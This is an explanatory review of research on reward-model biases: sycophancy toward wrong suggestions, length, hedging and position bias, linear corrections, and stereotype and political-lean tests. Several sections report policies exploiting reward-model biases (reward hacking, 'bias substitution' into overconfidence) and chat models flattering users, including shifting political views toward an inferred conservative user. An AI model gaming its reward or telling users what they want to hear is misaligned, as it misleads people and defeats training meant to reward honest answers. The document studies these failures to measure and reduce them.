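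It's doubtful that this is a bias. Text typical of a newer model may be better than text typical of an older one, and the measure doesn't control for quality. It also pools answers to different prompts, although only score differences between answers to the same prompt affect training. Fein and colleagues make the same objection about pooling to a rival method for correcting length bias.

Matching a reward model to its policy seems to matter. In *RewardBench 2*, a Tulu policy had an average benchmark score of 54.1 before reinforcement learning. Reward models built on Tulu and trained on suitable prompts raised it to around 60. Those built on Llama Instruct raised it to at most 56.4, even though they were more accurate on RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues suggest sensitivity to style could partly explain this.

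### Agreement with a wrong suggestion

Human labels are one possible source of sycophancy, but its level varies between reward models built with these three recipes and three base models. Fein and colleagues took only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, added a user's suggested answer to each, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong suggestion.

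| Reward model | All questions (%) | GSM8K | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63 | 86.9 | 55.3 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 43 | 59.6 | 34.6 | 33.6 | 54.5 |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 24 | 25.2 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 36.5 |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 31 | 51.0 | 23.9 | 11.7 | 30.5 |
| AllenAI Llama, 8B | 58 | 75.6 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 55.4 |

The larger Qwen model switched less often than the smaller one on all four question sets. The training recipe made a bigger difference. AllenAI's model switched about twice as often overall as Skywork's Llama model. The effect of the base model is less clear. Llama was more sycophantic than Qwen overall, mainly because of the mathematics questions, but it was less sycophantic on PlausibleQA and BigBench.

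AllenAI's model seems to give the user's suggestion a lot of weight whether or not it is correct. When the suggestion was correct, the model chose it 99.6% of the time, compared with 89.3% for Skywork's Llama model, which sometimes switched away from a correct answer after the user endorsed it.

### What two sizes can establish

The table collects the results for the matched pairs. Lower is better in every row except the one for confidence.

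| Measure | Qwen, 0.6B → 8B | Skywork 8B, Qwen → Llama | Llama 8B, Skywork → AllenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on long solutions (points) | 11.8 → 13.9 | 13.9 → 7.5 | 7.5 → 25.0 |
| Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | 30.6 → 23.1 | 23.1 → 27.1 | 27.1 → 22.6 |
| Match between confidence and correctness | 0.07 → 0.18 | 0.18 → 0.35 | 0.35 → 0.27 |
| Spread across option positions (points) | 9.8 → 5.4 | 5.4 → 4.5 | 4.5 → 8.3 |
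| Average correlation with model style | 0.12 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.11 | 0.11 → 0.08 |
| Agreement with wrong suggestions (%) | 43 → 24 | 24 → 31 | 31 → 58 |

The larger Qwen model did better on everything except length, which is decent evidence that size can help when the training recipe stays the same. But size is not enough, since AllenAI's 8-billion-parameter model agreed with wrong suggestions more often than Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model.

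Agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 43% to 24% as the parameter count grew about 13-fold, but two sizes can't establish a trend. Another 13-fold increase, to about 107 billion parameters, would lower the rate to 5% if it removed the same number of percentage points, or to 13% if it removed the same proportion. If the rate were already close to a floor of 20%, the increase would barely change it.

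There is also only one trained model of each size. The published margins of error reflect the choice of test questions, not the randomness of training. Eisenstein and colleagues found differences between random seeds, so a second 0.6-billion-parameter model might give somewhat different results.

In Yao and colleagues' terms, the larger model may also just have a bigger lead for the correct answer, while the user's suggestion has as strong an effect as before. The choice of questions probably puts the larger model at a disadvantage, because it answers more of them correctly and is therefore also tested on harder ones, so the true improvement may be larger than the table shows.

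*RewardBench 2* includes questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The score on these questions depends on whether a model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the correct answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that the score for its Qwen3 models rose from 34.0 at 0.6 billion parameters to 48.7 at 1.7 billion, 67.4 at 4 billion and 72.9 at 8 billion. Arbitrary preferences among correct answers are therefore smaller in larger models relative to differences in correctness, though they may not be smaller in absolute terms.

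The benefit of size may depend on the recipe. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested two GRM reward models built on Llama. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy was 48.9% with 3 billion parameters and 50.9% with 8 billion. Skywork's Llama models of the same two sizes differed by almost 19 points. The two GRMs may differ in more than size, but their results are a reason not to generalise from one series.

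### Judges that write out their reasoning

Some reward models, like chatbots used as judges, read two answers together and write out a judgement before choosing. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such chatbots on pairs in which the wrong answer was assertive and the correct one hedged. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. In a verbosity test on GSM8K, they scored 94.0%, 76.4% and 95.0% respectively. These judges appear less sensitive to hedging than the five reward models, but they are also much larger and faced different questions. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) isolates the effect of reasoning better because it ran the same judges with and without it. Average consistency across several biases, excluding verbosity, rose from 83–91% to 91–94% with reasoning. Judges that compare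 answers also have a position bias, meaning that swapping the two answers can change the verdict. Claude's choice stayed the same after the swap in 87.4% of cases. Training doesn't easily remove this bias. In *ConsistRM* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning improved consistency by only 1.4 points, compared with 5.3 for a method designed for the purpose.

### Removing a bias from the final layer

Fein and colleagues also propose mechanistic reward shaping, a correction that needs no retraining. The final layer of a reward model computes the score as $r = w \cdot h + c$, a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state, $h$, plus a constant. The correction assumes that a feature such as length corresponds to a single direction in the space of possible $h$.

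The first step is to collect examples with and without the feature, such as long and short versions of the same correct solutions. The next is to average $h$ over each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $p$, known as a linear probe. For every new answer, the correction then subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

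With $\alpha = 1$ it removes that part completely. Putting $h'$ into the formula for the score gives

$$r' = \bigl(w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p\bigr) \cdot h + c$$

The whole correction therefore amounts to a single change in the final layer's weights.

Suppose $h$ has two entries, length and correctness, and the score is twice the correctness minus the length. A short correct solution with length 1 and correctness 3 scores 5. An equally correct solution with length 4 scores 2. A short incorrect solution with length 1 and correctness 2 scores 3, which is higher than the long correct one. Removing the length direction changes the three scores to 6, 6 and 4, so both correct solutions score above the incorrect one. The same correction would work on a reward model that gave longer solutions higher scores, because it sets the weight on length to zero whatever its sign.

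### Where the correction works

On GSM8K, the correction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and left its accuracy on short ones almost unchanged. The DeBERTa model's accuracy on long correct solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6% because it had relied only on length. Skywork's Llama model, which had the smallest bias, improved by only two points.

The correction for hedging reduced the average loss of accuracy to less than two points in every model, and the DeBERTa model became slightly more accurate with hedged answers. Most models still scored direct answers higher on questions they could answer correctly, and scored hedging more favorably on questions they couldn't. Position bias was harder to reduce. The spread across options fell from 22.3 to 6.4 points for the DeBERTa model, but hardly changed for the two Skywork models with the largest and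 smallest spreads.

When applied to stated confidence, the correction can remove useful information. At full strength, it cut the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's Llama model, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen model. At half strength, the Llama model's correlation stayed at 0.35. A developer would need questions with known answers to choose the right strength for each reward model.

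To check whether each feature lies along one direction, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect it from $h$, removed the direction the classifier used, and trained another. They report each classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example with the feature above a random one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. For length in AllenAI's model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction contained nearly all the length information a linear classifier could find. In the 0.6-billion Qwen model, it fell only from 1.000 to 0.770. This smaller model appears to encode length along several directions, which would make its length bias harder to remove by removing a single direction.

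### Why agreement is harder to remove

For agreement, the classifier had to distinguish agreeing with a wrong suggestion from agreeing with a right one, and its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.77 before anything was removed. Without a clear direction for agreement with wrong suggestions, the correction can only remove agreement in general.

On BigBench, the correction reduced the larger Qwen model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions where the model had been wrong and the user was right, it also reduced how often the model accepted the user's answer, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The correction therefore prevents more errors than it causes only if the first kind of question is at least about twice as common as the second. On GSM8K, it increased the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%.

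Fein and colleagues put style in the same category, but the evidence is weaker. They report no results from applying the correction to style, arguing that it is too entangled with content for one direction to capture. Their classifier test offers little support for that argument. In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the AUC for style fell from 0.850 to 0.534 after they removed a single direction, similar to the results for biases they consider simple.

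### Accuracy and best-of-N after the correction

Applying the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count a correction as harmless if the loss is reliably under five points. This margin is generous because about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

The corrections also shrink the differences between scores. For the larger Qwen model, the average difference between chosen and rejected answers fell from 10.7 to 5.5. Fein and colleagues see such narrowing as a sign that the correction has removed spurious differences. But if all score differences shrank by half, a KL penalty with the same $\beta$ would constrain the policy as much as doubling $\beta$ would have with the original scores. Developers would have to adjust $\beta$ before comparing policies.

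In best-of-64 sampling on new GSM8K problems, the length correction raised the DeBERTa model's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%. It changed accuracy for the four newer models by at most 0.2 points. Their scores barely correlated with length among these naturally written solutions, so there was little to correct. The penalty for 477-word solutions may seldom matter unless training leads a policy to write solutions that long.

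Liu and colleagues extended the method by choosing which features to correct for each new dataset, using only the answers and their original scores. This suits a bias like length, whose direction varies with the task. Across five reward models, their edits raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons by 8.3 points on average. Policies trained with one of the edited models were also less sycophantic, as judged by Claude Sonnet 5, with similar overall quality. A linear edit may therefore reduce some kinds of sycophancy, but a fair test would count agreement with correct users separately, as Fein and colleagues did.

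Correcting one feature at a time is riskier if several biases share a direction in a reward model's internal space. Lamparth and colleagues, who later re-tested the length correction, cite an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which sycophancy and length exploits occupied nearly the same region of that space. A policy that learned either exploit also showed more of the other.

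## Stereotypes and political lean across many reward models

A reward model that favours stereotypes about gender but disfavours stereotypes about religion may look neutral when a test averages the two. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models on social questions and found this pattern in several leading reward models. Sixteen are dedicated reward models, which have an output layer for the score. The other eleven are policies trained with DPO or a similar method, and their scores are implicit rewards.

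The researchers looked most closely at five dedicated reward models that do well on RewardBench. Skywork-8B, ArmoRM-8B and INF-ORM-70B use Llama base models, Eurus-7B uses Mistral, and InternLM2-7B uses neither. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Skywork-8B is older than the Skywork V2 series and was trained on 80,000 preference pairs.

### Stereotype tests as preference pairs

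StereoSet was originally built to test language models. Each item gives a short context and three possible next sentences. For the context "My professor is a Hispanic man", the stereotype is that he came to the country illegally, the anti-stereotype is that he is a legal citizen, and the third option is an unrelated sentence about a bruised knee. Ghazaryan and Dönmez treated the context as the user's message and each of the three sentences as a reply. One set of 2,123 pairs compares the stereotype with the anti-stereotype, and another compares it with the unrelated sentence.

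WinoGender has sentences about 60 occupations, each written in versions that differ only in a pronoun, such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash" and the same sentence with "she" or "they". Each combination of two pronouns gives 240 pairs. These are nearly ideal rewritten pairs, whereas two StereoSet continuations can also differ in tone and plausibility.

Neither test has a human label saying which reply is better, so the researchers report directional log-odds. If a reward model scores option $a$ above option $b$ in a share $\hat{p}_a$ of the pairs, then

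$$\text{log-odds}_{a/b} = \log \frac{\hat{p}_a}{1 - \hat{p}_a}$$

Skywork-8B preferred the anti-stereotype in 88 of the 242 gender pairs and the stereotype in the other 154. The log-odds are $\log(88/154)$, or −0.56. An even split gives zero, and on StereoSet a negative number means a preference for stereotypes.

This is the skew measure on a different scale. It also ignores the size of score differences, so it can be used to compare reward models with very different score ranges.

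### Opposite biases in one average

Skywork-8B preferred the anti-stereotype in only 36% of the gender pairs and 42% of the profession pairs, compared with 57% for race and 60% for religion. These differences largely cancel out in the total, which looks nearly neutral at 1,042 of 2,123 pairs (log-odds of −0.04). Weighting the four categories equally wouldn't reveal the problem, because the average would still be 49%.

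| Reward model | All StereoSet pairs | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | WinoGender, "she" over "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | −0.04 | −0.56 | −0.32 | 0.29 | 0.42 | −1.01 |
| ArmoRM-8B | −0.17 | −0.69 | −0.44 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| INF-ORM-70B | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.44 | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.13 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.37 | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Eurus-7B | −0.21 | −0.58 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

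There are only 78 religion pairs, so InternLM2-7B is the only one of the five whose religion score clearly differs from zero. The gender and profession results are firmer. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured profession stereotypes, while none significantly favoured the opposite. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype.

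Ghazaryan and Dönmez infer that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not gender and occupational ones. The result could also arise because the racial and religious stereotypes in the test are more often insulting. In the professor example, only the stereotypical continuation accuses the man of breaking the law. A reward model that had learned to avoid accusations would pick the anti-stereotype even if it had learned nothing about stereotypes. Testing pairs with equally polite continuations would help separate the two explanations.

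The comparison with unrelated sentences tests whether a reward model avoids stereotypes even when the alternative makes no sense. Four of the five models scored the stereotype above the irrelevant sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs, as they should if their scores reflect the context. InternLM2-7B and OffsetBias-8B appear to overcorrect. InternLM2-7B scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56% of pairs, and OffsetBias-8B, which its developers trained on data designed to remove biases, did so in 69%.

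Across the 16 dedicated models, a stronger preference for anti-stereotypes went with a weaker preference for coherent sentences (a rank correlation of 0.63). Some of this link is built into the test, because the same stereotypical sentence appears in both comparisons. If a model gives that sentence a low score for any reason, its preference for anti-stereotypes will look stronger and its preference for coherent sentences weaker.

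### Two tests of gender bias

Of the five models, ArmoRM-8B has the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet, but it looks unbiased on WinoGender. It scored "she" above "he" in 122 of 240 pairs, and preferred each pronoun for almost the same number of occupations. Six of the 16 dedicated models showed no clear preference on WinoGender, but three of those six significantly favoured gender stereotypes on StereoSet.

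The two tests probably give different results because the WinoGender figure measures a general preference for one pronoun, so opposite stereotypes can cancel out in it, just as categories do in the StereoSet average. For example, a reward model that always preferred "he" for 30 occupations people associate with men and "she" for 30 they associate with women would follow the stereotype every time, yet its WinoGender log-odds would be zero and its occupations would be evenly split. Sorting the occupations by how many women work in them would show whether this explains ArmoRM-8B's result.

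The models also differed in which pronoun they preferred. Skywork-8B preferred "he" in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-7B preferred "she" in 65%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that pronoun preferences depend largely on the individual training run. That is plausible, but they tested only one trained copy of each model, so the differences could also come from the base models or the preference pairs. With demographic prefixes, for instance, changing the preference pairs had a large effect on which group a reward model preferred.

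### Adding an instruction to the prompt

The StereoSet and WinoGender prompts contain no instruction, unlike most of the conversations reward models are trained on. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore repeated the tests with an explicit request to continue the text or complete the sentence.

On StereoSet, this reversed 13% to 23% of the choices between stereotype and anti-stereotype, but preferences by category mostly kept their direction. InternLM2-7B changed the most. Its overall score fell from 0.37 to −0.22, and it now preferred the irrelevant sentence in only 13% of pairs. It may therefore have seemed to trade coherence for fairness only because of an unusual prompt.

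Small differences between models on WinoGender mean very little, because the models' choices change easily. The instruction changed between 9% and 32% of them. Skywork-8B's preference for "he" shrank from −1.01 to −0.44, while ArmoRM-8B went from 0.03 to −0.35, so the model that had looked unbiased now preferred "he". Scoring identical text in batches of a different size changed between 2% and 20% of choices, since some score differences are as small as rounding errors.

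Prompt wording also affects results on tests with correct answers. In a set of everyday moral judgements, INF-ORM-70B, the model with the highest RewardBench score, scored the acceptable action higher in only 39.4% of properly matched pairs when the prompt was a fixed question about whether an action was acceptable. It did so in 99.6% of pairs when the prompt asked for a description of an acceptable action. The low first result came from the prompt format rather than a failure of moral judgement.

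### Benchmark rank and model family

RewardBench scores were available for 24 of the 27 models. These scores were a good predictor of average accuracy on three tests with labelled answers, which covered safety, moral norms and ethics (rank correlation 0.80). On StereoSet, the correlation was 0.56 for race, 0.52 for religion and −0.37 for gender, where a positive value means that higher-ranked models avoid stereotypes more. The gender figure could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

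The links for race and religion come mostly from differences between families of base models. Suppose two models from one family have benchmark scores of 92 and 94 and race scores of 0.4 and 0.3, and two from another have benchmark scores of 70 and 72 and race scores of −0.3 and −0.4. Across all four, a higher benchmark score goes with less stereotyping, but within each family the model with the higher benchmark score shows more. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez subtracted each family's average from both variables to remove the family differences, the correlations fell to −0.06 for race and −0.01 for religion.

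So choosing a higher-ranked reward model from the same family probably would not reduce these stereotypes. The result fits Christian and colleagues' finding that base-model values can persist through preference training, but it doesn't establish that the base model is the cause, because reward models from one family often share preference data too. INF-ORM-70B, for example, was trained on a modified version of Skywork-8B's preference pairs.

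### What an implicit reward leaves out

The negative correlation for gender arises because the eleven policies have gender scores near zero and mostly rank low on the benchmark, while the dedicated models favour gender stereotypes and include all the highest-ranked models. Among the 13 dedicated models with a benchmark score, the correlation for gender was 0.18, and the correlation for race rose to 0.73.

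An implicit reward measures only the change from the starting policy, so it leaves out inherited bias. A dedicated reward model scores a reply directly, and its score can include whatever the base model contributed. If the starting policy was twice as likely to write the stereotype as the anti-stereotype, and the trained policy still is, the two replies get the same implicit reward. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that the policies are less biased, only that preference training didn't change the balance much.

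The comparison with unrelated sentences supports this reading. One policy, MMPO-Gemma-7B, preferred the irrelevant sentence in about 94% of pairs. A chatbot that usually wrote irrelevant sentences would be useless, so the implicit reward evidently doesn't describe what the policy would write. Length may also contribute. An implicit reward sums one log-ratio per token, and the irrelevant sentences are shorter, which raises their relative reward if most of the log-ratios are negative.

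### Larger models in the same family

Benchmark rank can't stand in for size, because the third-ranked model in the pool, Skywork-8B, has only 8 billion parameters and ranks above many larger models. The full results include a few comparisons between sizes, and the best is between Skywork-8B and INF-ORM-70B. Both were trained from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 on nearly the same preference pairs, though INF-ORM's developers also weighted each pair by how much better GPT-4o judged the chosen answer to be.

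INF-ORM-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller model, but about the same preference for gender stereotypes (−0.52 against −0.56) and a slightly stronger one for occupational stereotypes (−0.44 against −0.32). Its pronoun preference is much weaker (−0.13 against −1.01). With the added instruction, the gap narrows, but the larger model still has the weaker preference (0.13 against −0.44). The margins of error on the gender stereotype scores are about ±0.27, so the larger model could be moderately better or worse on that measure.

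The InternLM2 series gives a second comparison. From 7 to 20 billion parameters, the race score rose from 0.72 to 0.82 and the religion score from 0.69 to 0.87, both changes small enough to be due to chance. The pronoun preference switched from "she" (0.42) to "he" (−0.17). Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test the 1.8-billion-parameter version.

Reward models of the same size can differ by more than this. AllenAI has two 70-billion-parameter models, one built on Llama Instruct and the other on Tulu. On the pronoun test, the Llama-based model scored −0.42, preferring "she" in 40% of pairs, and the Tulu-based model scored 1.19, preferring "she" in 77%.

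The pool also includes the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model, which was trained on millions of forum votes and relied less on length than the smaller WorldPM models. It preferred the anti-stereotype in about 45% of StereoSet pairs, a slight lean towards stereotypes. The pool doesn't include the smaller WorldPM models, so this result doesn't show whether scale reduced the lean.

### Scoring political statements

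People widely agree on which results are better on stereotype tests, but not on tests of political opinion. A reward model that scores left-leaning and right-leaning statements equally is not necessarily accurate or fair. The research can show which statements score higher and whether that changes with model size.

For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. They scored the statements with three public reward models and measured lean as the difference between the two average scores, divided by the pooled standard deviation. All three models gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was larger in the larger models, but the models also differed in training data and method.

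The statements in a pair can differ in more than politics. Examples in MIT News' *Study*, an account of the research, include a left-leaning statement that the law should mandate paid family leave "to support working parents" and a right-leaning one that employers should decide. Only the first includes a reason, so a reward model that rewards explanations might score it higher regardless of its politics.

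Fulay and colleagues checked the statements by having a small language model classify them. On average, it gave left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal and right-leaning statements a 65% probability of being conservative, so the right-leaning statements were somewhat less distinct. Some used language more typical of the left, such as one that supported school choice by appealing to families' values and preferences.

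### Reward models trained on facts

Human preference data could easily contain political opinions, so Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models to separate true statements from false ones. They used Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and four datasets: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained each model on each dataset five times, using different splits of the data.

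Left-leaning statements received the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size. At first sight, this is one of the clearest cases of a bias getting worse with more parameters, because the base models come from one family and the training data are the same.

However, Fulay and colleagues updated all the weights of the smallest model but used low-rank adaptation for the other two, so only the comparison between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters keeps the training method constant. The chart of these results also shows average raw scores. If a larger reward model separates true from false statements by a wider margin, it may spread all its scores more widely, which would widen the political gap too. Dividing each gap by the spread of scores, as Fulay and colleagues did for the three public models, would test this.

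They ruled out two simpler explanations fairly well. First, they searched the training data for political content, found it in about 2% of the misconceptions dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. Second, they trained a simple classifier that counts sequences of up to three words, to test whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared features such as negation. The classifier reproduced the lean on only one of the four datasets, the facts written by language models, so wording may explain that result.

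Neither control shows that learning to recognise truth caused the lean. The base model might already have associated left-leaning statements with higher-quality text, and any training on well-written answers might bring this out. Training the same models with the true and false labels swapped would be a strong test, because the lean should reverse if learning to recognise truth caused it.

The political lean doesn't follow a simple pattern across topics either. A regression on the three public models implies that left-leaning statements on climate change scored about 1.4 points higher than right-leaning ones, while right-leaning statements on taxation scored about 0.1 points higher. In the models trained on facts, left-leaning statements scored higher on labour unions and right-leaning ones scored higher on the death penalty. These figures pool reward models with different score ranges, so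 their direction is more informative than their size.

### Explanations for the lean

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that training a model to be harmless and honest inevitably makes it lean left. Hagendorff sees avoiding harm and treating people fairly as closer to progressive priorities. Hagendorff also argues that honesty conflicts with positions that reject scientific consensus, and considers such positions more common on the far right. If this is right, removing the lean would mean weakening the training.

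Hagendorff's argument about honesty could explain the result on climate change. It is less convincing for unions, where people disagree largely about values, and it doesn't explain why models trained on facts preferred right-leaning statements on the death penalty. The argument about harmlessness depends on which values developers choose to train for, and Hagendorff acknowledges that a conservative framework might give more weight to loyalty, authority and tradition. Reward scores can't settle whether the resulting lean is a fault, because that is a political question.

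The base models' training text is another possible source of political lean. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples from several training datasets. In The Pile, Pythia's training text, they found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, although about 94% of documents were neutral or not political. The ratio was 4.46 in a set of preference pairs for DPO. In a test on news articles, their classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so the true ratios could be higher.

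Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in each dataset with those of the model trained on it, across eight policy issues. The correlations were between 0.88 and 0.96 for the Falcon and OLMo 3 models, including versions that had not yet had preference training. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave many invalid answers. The evidence is therefore weakest for the only family that Fulay and colleagues used. Ceron and colleagues also stress that these are correlations, and that nobody has shown that changing the mix of documents would change a model's positions by a similar amount.

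If the lean does come from pretraining, a larger model might learn it more thoroughly. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found that larger chat models leaned further left when answering the 38 questions of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting guide. They placed each model on a scale from −100% (left) to 100% (right) according to its agreement with the parties in parliament. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and larger ones averaged 22%. But the sample was small, and newer models leaned further left than older ones of similar size. The study also tested language models' answers, not reward models' scores.

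### Other measures of political opinion

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models with survey respondents instead of using opposing statements. Seven reward models scored each possible answer to questions from US opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into probabilities using the same exponential formula as the Bradley-Terry model, then measured how closely those probabilities matched the answers of 60 demographic groups.

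The groups that best matched the reward models included people from the American South and people with less formal education, which is unexpected given the left-leaning results. The groups ranked in a similar order across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. People with strong political ideologies tended to match poorly.

The method may have produced some of this pattern. When a reward model's scores are close together, the formula gives every answer nearly the same probability. This flat distribution will most resemble groups whose members disagree with one another and least resemble groups with strong shared views. Repeating the comparison with the scores rescaled to a common spread would show how much of the agreement remains.

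Elle also added a description of a demographic group to the prompt to test whether the reward models would move towards that group's opinions. The effects were small, and most models matched the group's opinions better without the description. Chat models seem to respond much more to information about the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six chat models leaned left by default but shifted strongly to the right when the prompt identified the user as a conservative Republican. Those that leaned furthest left by default shifted most. Part of a chat model's measured lean may therefore be sycophancy towards an assumed type of user, and its lean need not match that of the reward model used to train it.

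## Penalising length and getting overconfidence instead

A developer who finds that a reward model overvalues length can subtract a penalty for every word and train a policy on the corrected score. When Lamparth and colleagues tried this, the policy wrote shorter answers but also became overconfident and got fewer factual questions right. They call this bias substitution, meaning that fixing one bias makes the policy exploit another.

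### Three penalties and twelve training runs

The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and the reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the Skywork V2 series. For 600 steps, the researchers trained the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to each prompt with their group average. The reward was

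$$r' = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four random seeds for each value. At $\lambda = 8$, an answer of 200 tokens loses 16 points and one of 100 tokens loses 8. That is a heavy penalty. In the Qwen reward model of the same size and series, chosen and rejected answers differed by only 10.7 points on average.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
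|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Match between confidence and correctness | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row gives the chance that a random correct answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions that the policy answers in its own words. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and the policy did not give in to users significantly more often.

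Training with the length penalty raised stated confidence by four points and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by fifteen, so most of the new overconfidence comes from lost accuracy. Training without the penalty left both at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the change to hedging. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, for which the strongest penalty deducts 0.7 points. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already score hedged answers lower, so dropping the phrase raises a policy's reward in two ways. This explains the higher confidence well but the lost accuracy less well, because deleting a hedge doesn't make an answer wrong. A short answer leaves less room to recall related facts before giving a name or a date, which could lower TriviaQA accuracy without any bias in the reward model. Having the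 trained policies answer the same questions at a fixed, greater length would help separate the two explanations.

It's also unclear how much length bias this reward model had. In Fein and colleagues' tests, its scores barely correlated with length on general prompts, and it slightly penalised long solutions in mathematics. The added length penalty was a fixed number rather than an estimate of the model's bias, so it probably overcorrected and put longer answers at a disadvantage. A correction matched to the measured bias might do less harm.

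### How removing one bonus raises another feature

Lamparth and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simple model. In a version with round numbers, the score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, and only quality has real value. Among the starting policy's answers, each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Longer answers tend to be less confident (correlation −0.5) and slightly better (correlation 0.3). Confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

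With normally distributed features, the ideal KL-penalised policy has different averages from the starting policy but the same spread and correlations. The new average of feature $j$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_j] = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \rho_{jk}\,w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of feature $k$ in the score and $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between the two features. The table gives the averages for $\beta = 1$, before and after a developer sets the weight on length to zero.

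| Feature | Average with the length bonus | Average without it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quality | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Confidence doubles even though its weight in the score is still 1. The length bonus had kept confidence lower because long answers contained more hedges. Quality falls because longer answers were also slightly better.

If longer answers had been the more confident ones, removing the length bonus would have lowered confidence too. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in an untargeted biased feature, including a fall, as a redirection of the bias. In the simulation they label "harmful substitution", the second feature falls by 0.16. Few developers would call that trading one bias for another, so the label is broader than it sounds.

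They also looked for such correlations in real text. Eight language models wrote 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy too, although the researchers detected no such effect in the training runs. When they classified the models' positions by a separate yes-or-no verdict, the difference shrank to 15 characters and could be due to chance.

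### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify the results of a correction by whether it raises or lowers the true quality of a policy's answers and whether it changes other biased features.

| Change in true quality | Other biased features stay the same | Another biased feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| No change | No effect | Neutral substitution |
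| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty caused harmful substitution, if TriviaQA accuracy is an acceptable measure of quality.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong, or because the feature was a partial sign of quality and removing it discards useful information. A developer can check which by applying the correction at several partial strengths. If quality improves at some intermediate strength, the full correction was too strong. If quality falls at every strength, the feature was probably informative.

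The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate the correction. In another simulation, changing only the average length of those answers changed the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection. The theorem covers ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of these. It holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

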